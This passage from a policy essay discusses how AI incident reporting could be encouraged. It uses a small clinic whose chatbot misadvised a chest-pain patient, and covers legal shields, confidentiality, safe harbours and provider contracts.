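The law can begin by stating that a report is not an admission of fault, as American device law does. This has no downside and removes one worry, but a lawyer can still use the facts in the report. In a survey of health-care providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of the physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not order the release of their reports. What physicians say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did, but they are very similar to the people who would decide whether to report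 case A.

Shielding reports from court may deprive the patient of evidence they need. The fairest compromise is probably to protect the report but not the transcript. The clinic could then admit to the regulator that it should have tested the bot on urgent symptoms, and the patient could still obtain the conversation in which the bot said to wait.

Confidentiality protects small firms better than anonymity. The regulator knows who reported, so it can ask follow-up questions, but it keeps the name from the public. Anonymous reports often reveal the firm anyway. In a town with one clinic, a report about "a clinic in this town whose chatbot misadvised a patient with chest pain" identifies the clinic. Wei and Heim also report that people still fear exposure even in systems that collect no names.

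Raju and Ravindran would remove the names of both the reporter and the responsible organisation when they publish an incident. That protects the clinic, but it goes too far if it also hides the product, because the other 199 clinics need to know which chatbot to check. A regulator could publish the product's name and withhold the clinic's.

To address the threat of fines, GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbours, which legally protect companies that report early and candidly. The proposal is aimed at frontier developers but may suit a six-person firm better, because the firm has no lawyers to advise it on the penalties it would risk by reporting. A business that reported on time would not be fined over that incident, but it would still have to compensate anyone it harmed. Firms that knew about an incident and didn't report it could be penalised.

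Contracts matter most under the tiered rule, which relies on the provider to act on reports. Raju and Ravindran want contracts to set out each party's responsibilities, and they expect deployers to watch for harm and tell the vendor. Contracts should also require the provider to give a contact address, acknowledge a report within a day or two, report deaths and serious injuries to the regulator, and warn other customers whose systems have the same fault. They should bar the provider from cancelling a customer's account for reporting, or from using a confidentiality clause to keep the customer away from the regulator.

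Providers don't yet do even the first of these reliably. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 leading AI developers and found that six explicitly described a channel for reporting problems. Some developers may have channels that their policies don't mention, and the makers of clinic chatbots may do better or worse than this group.

A clinic on a standard monthly subscription can't negotiate the provider's terms. Lawmakers would have to put the obligations into every such contract by statute, much as the GDPR already requires a company that handles data for others to tell them about a breach.
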